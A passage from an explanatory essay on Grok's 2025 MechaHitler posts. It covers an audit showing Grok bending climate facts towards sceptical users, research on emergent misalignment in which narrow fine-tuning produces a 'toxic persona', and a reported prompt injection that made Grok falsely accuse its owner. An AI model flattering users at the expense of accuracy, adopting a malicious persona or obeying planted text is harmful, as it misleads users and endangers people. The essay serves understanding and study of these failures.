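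Grok 4.3, tested in July 2026, scored 10.00 with both the sympathetic and the neutral users and never refused to answer. It had 50 conversations with each kind of user, with three scored answers in each. The result is good but less impressive than it looks, because the other five systems all scored above 9.6 with the same users. Timoneda also reached Grok through xAI's developer interface, so there were no hidden instructions, quarrelling strangers or retrieved posts. Since the private Grok chat reportedly stayed normal on 8 July 2025, Grok might well have passed this test on the day of the posts.

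Climate change was a harder test for Grok. On this topic, a 10 meant agreeing with the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by humans.

| System | User reveals no view | User strongly sceptical | User strongly accepts the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.84 | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
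| Gemma 4 | 10.00 | 9.47 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.64 | 6.78 | 8.35 |

Most of Grok's answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is. Roughly a quarter fully agreed with the sceptic. When the user pressed for a direct answer, Grok moved back towards the consensus by an average of 0.85 points each time. Gemma, a Google model, often declined to answer sceptics but mostly stuck to the evidence when it did answer.

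This is close to a direct test of truth-seeking, because the facts about the climate do not depend on who is asking. Grok, whose owner talks about truth more than the owners of the other five systems do, changed its answer the most. Pleasing the user explains much of this, but not all, since Grok also scored lower with people who accepted the evidence than with people who had revealed no view.

The audit also helps show which parts of Krugman's argument are right. Grok 4.3 usually declined to take a side on abortion but leaned towards restriction when it took one, and it condemned Nazism every time. So xAI has a model that leans conservative on a question of values and is neither vile nor insane. Grok's accuracy suffered on a question of fact. Timoneda compared Grok 4.3 with conversations recorded from Grok 3 in February 2026, but reports that comparison only for abortion. Because there is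 no correct answer on abortion to measure against, the comparison cannot show whether Grok has become more truthful.

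## Do the posts show that models are brittle and open to manipulation by their owners?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised large language models, took the posts as a warning about the people who own such models. vintagedave's *AI Expert Gary Marcus Warns of Oligarch Influence After Grok's Hitler Controversy* reports that he said in an interview that powerful technology owners could use biased AIs to gain outsized influence over the public. In December 2025 he made a more technical complaint about language models, reported in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, that "you can't really align them". A developer can tell a model not to make things up or harm people, and it may still do either.

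Marcus claims both that models are brittle, so that small changes to them have effects nobody can predict, and that owners can make a model express their own views. These claims are in tension, because an unpredictable model is hard to use for promoting its owner's views. If Musk did not want Grok to praise Hitler, the posts are good evidence of brittleness but much weaker evidence of an owner's control.

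Marcus's examples of brittleness also differ from what happened to Grok. He describes models that fail to follow their instructions. By xAI's account, Grok followed its instructions, including the one to match the tone of a thread, and still produced posts the company did not want.

### Was this what Musk wanted?

James Medlock, a political commentator on X, called the posts a case of "succeeding at alignment, given Elon's posts". He thought they were embarrassing only because they reflected Musk's opinions so openly. Yudkowsky found this "over-cynical" and replied that a bot calling itself MechaHitler served neither Musk's interests nor his intentions, since it made the fight against "woke" AI look bad and alienated powerful people. He added that X had immediately stopped the bot from posting.

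"Immediately" is an exaggeration, as the faulty update had been live for 16 hours. But xAI switched off the bot's replies the day before it launched a new model, which is hard to explain if the company was happy with them. A weaker version of Medlock's view is more plausible. Musk had asked for politically incorrect answers, and he bears some responsibility for the direction Grok took, even if he never meant it to go so far.

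Other commentators saw the episode mainly as a lesson about power. A commentary from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, argues that it shows how much influence creators have over AI tools, since a few extra prompts seem to have changed Grok's output massively. The computer scientists Foulds, Feldman and Pan (2025) write that the May and July incidents show how developers can "deliberately" abuse alignment techniques. That word fits May better than July, because in May somebody edited the prompt on purpose and the replies suited Musk's views. But the replies were so out of place that users noticed at once, and the edit failed as propaganda.

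### What small changes to a prompt can do

In *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci attributes the brittleness to how language models work. She calls them "plausibility engines", which produce whatever seems most plausible given their training data, including the worst of the internet. System prompts are "just guidelines" that let developers nudge a model but not control it, unlike ordinary computer code, which gives a machine precise instructions.

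Tufekci blames the posts on the public "politically incorrect" line, which was probably not enough to cause them. The hidden instructions support her argument better. xAI wrote those instructions itself but still had to run ablations to find out which of them caused the posts.

Grok 4's trouble with its surname is a smaller but clearer example, because nobody had told the model to be provocative and the user's question was harmless. Publicity about the first failure was enough to cause another. According to The Decoder, xAI fixed this with the same new prompt line that told Grok not to rely on Musk's stated views. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, records that xAI added this line to the X bot's prompt on 12 July, along with a blunter one: "You never parrot the crap from context."

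Such repairs deal with failures that have already happened. Before July 2025, no developer would have thought to protect a chatbot against questions about its surname.

A few days after the posts, Musk wrote on X that he had spent several hours trying to find a system prompt that would make Grok neither "woke" nor MechaHitler. He said he had failed because there was too much garbage in the foundation model, meaning the model that pretraining produces. His remedy was to choose the next model's training data more carefully. This explanation suits Musk, since it blames the internet and not xAI's instructions, but in giving it Grok's owner also admitted that he could not get the behaviour he wanted by prompt.

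Text from strangers can have the same effect as a developer's mistake. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination. Grok's own output attributed this to a prompt injection, in which somebody plants text that the model then treats as an instruction. Grok's explanations of its own faults are not reliable, but if this one is right, outsiders could still make the bot produce false accusations against its owner a year after the MechaHitler posts.

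### What small amounts of training can do

Some of the most striking evidence of brittleness comes from experiments on training. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but on unrelated questions it also began to talk of killing people and taking over the world. Tufekci notes that it praised Hitler.

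It did not do this every time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known rate of bad answers, about 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked because the results were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

The most informative results in the experiment come from two comparison models, neither of which showed the effect. Betley's team trained one on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports. This suggests that the effect depended on what the code implied about whoever would write it, and not only on learning to write bad code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one explanation, which is that a model trained on billions of documents keeps track of what kind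 of author it is imitating. On this account, skilful but harmful answers are evidence of a malicious author, and once the model has shifted towards that author, its answers on every subject are affected.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports something like this inside GPT-4o. The researchers used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into individual features, and compared the model before and after bad training. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", had become much more active. When they turned it up in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they turned it down in the damaged versions, their answers became less malicious. The bad training did not have to involve code either. When the researchers told a version trained on wrong car maintenance advice that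 they needed money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

*Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested the idea in another way, by first locating a small set of persona directions in a model before any bad training. Blocking these directions during the bad training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that a model may also lose some of its ability to keep different characters apart.

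MechaHitler sounds very like the chatbots in these results, which take on a villain's character after a small intervention. But the results all concern training, so emergent misalignment explains Grok's posts only if xAI had retrained the model, and outsiders do not know whether it had.

The kind of data would matter too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. If xAI had trained Grok on the statements Musk collected from X users, the danger would have depended partly on whether it used the raw posts or turned them into answers for Grok to imitate.

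There is also evidence that an evil character produced by a prompt differs from one produced by training. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close questions were to the training data in the model's internal representations. After bad training, the model gave more evil answers to questions that were closer to that data, with an average correlation between distance and evil of −0.73. They found no such pattern when they produced the evil character with a prompt. The closest match to Grok's situation is an experiment by Afonin and colleagues, which Schreiber and Goldstein describe. Bad examples placed in the context, with no training, led to broad misalignment in 2–17% of answers when the examples concerned medicine or security, but in none when they were insecure code.

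The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models, both very large. It appeared late in training, after the models had mostly learned the task, so in 71% of the affected runs developers could have avoided it by stopping early, with little loss of performance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that some of it may come from superficial features of the training data. Li and colleagues found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, in the training data cut the rate of bad answers by about half on average. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread at all, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark study from November.

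These results make the models look brittle. If the format of the examples can halve the effect, a developer who does not test for it will have trouble predicting whether a training set is safe. The misalignment is also as easy to remove as it is to cause. Wang and colleagues removed it completely with 200 harmless examples.

### How far has Musk moved Grok?

The best evidence that an owner can control a model comes from Grok's less dramatic answers. To test Grok's politics, the New York Times ran Grok's old prompts through xAI's developer interface. This reproduced its older behaviour without the arguments and retrieved posts it encounters on X, so the prompts are the most likely cause of the differences.

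Some of the changes followed Musk's complaints closely. The Decoder reports that under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right was more violent, citing a lack of "neutral statistics", but under the July prompt it named the left. On 8 July Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. WBUR (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite concerns.

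xAI had quickly and cheaply moved Grok towards its owner's politics with a few sentences. But FlowingData reads Grok's leftward shift on social issues as a sign of the limits Musk faces.

Later versions also lean toward his views on some of those issues. Timoneda compared how Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 answered questions about abortion in 2026. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its first answers. Grok 4.3 took a position more often. It still adapted its position to conservative users but no longer to liberal ones. Timoneda warns that the data show a change between releases but not its cause. Nobody can rerun the comparison now that xAI has withdrawn Grok 3.

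Grok still contradicts Musk, sometimes embarrassingly. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Grok told users he was not a good person and listed reasons, from spreading misinformation to labour practices at his companies. In November 2026 Musk replied to a meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade, and a user asked Grok whether he was talking to a Nazi account. Grok answered yes, quoted the account's praise of Nazis and added that Musk had replied to it several times before. But *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) also reports that Grok had called the meme's claims "mostly accurate" when Musk himself asked about it.

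Two replies prove little about a bot that writes thousands a day, but they do show why an owner's partial control can matter. Someone who wants to influence public opinion does not have to choose every answer, and can tolerate an occasional insult if the average answer moves toward his views. This removes much of the tension between Marcus's two claims, because xAI could shift Grok's average answer on many subjects and still be unable to predict what it would say to a troll.

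### Was xAI just careless?

An obvious reply is that competent testing would have caught all this. 80,000 Hours points out that the update ran for 16 hours even though xAI had promised a monitoring team in May. Mowshowitz says that even a company with innocent intentions should test changes like the public line first. A trial run on a few hundred real threads from X, including insults, would probably have exposed the hidden instructions too. The reply is convincing about 8 July, when the failure was so crude, but testing would help less with rare failures, or with ones that nobody has thought to test for, like the surname.

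If Mowshowitz is right that the public line would not have done this to other companies' models, the brittleness is more a feature of Grok than of language models in general. But nobody has published a test of the hidden instructions on those models, and other companies have had failures of their own. Tufekci recalls that in 2024 Google told Gemini not to make its pictures of people too white and male, and it produced Black Nazis and female popes. Google had good intentions and far more experience than xAI, but did not foresee what its instruction would do.

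Roon, who works at OpenAI, thinks the remedy is better post-training. In the discussion that Mowshowitz reproduces, Roon says it is hard to "prompt your way out of" a model's worldview and taboos because they are deeply ingrained. He says a company that wants a right-leaning chatbot should instead write thousands of tasteful answers to touchy questions and train the model on them. Mowshowitz agrees that this takes skill and expects companies to keep lacking it.

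If Roon is right, careful training would make a model less brittle and also give its owner more power. A model whose character withstands trolls and stray instructions will keep whatever character its owner chose, including a slanted one. The slant would also be harder to detect, because the model would not start praising Hitler.

OpenAI trains its models to follow its published Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave and whose instructions take priority. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude, which Claude uses to produce and judge examples for its own training. Adding the wrong file to a prompt does not erase what a model has learned this way. In Timoneda's audit, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models held firm with climate sceptics, but so did DeepSeek's and Mistral's, so the audit cannot show that the written principles were the reason. Further training can also weaken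 what a model has learned. Betley's team undid much of OpenAI's training of GPT-4o with only 6,000 examples.

Publishing the instructions at least lets outsiders see what an owner is trying to do. Users found the February line about Musk and Trump by reading Grok's prompt, and the New York Times needed the old versions for its analysis. *Who Controls the Conversation?* notes that users normally cannot see when a company changes a prompt or what the change does. But on 8 July the prompt xAI had published did not include the hidden instructions, so a user who checked it would have identified the wrong cause. Changes made in training are even harder to see. A published constitution gives a company's stated aims for a model, but readers have to test the model to find out whether it meets them.
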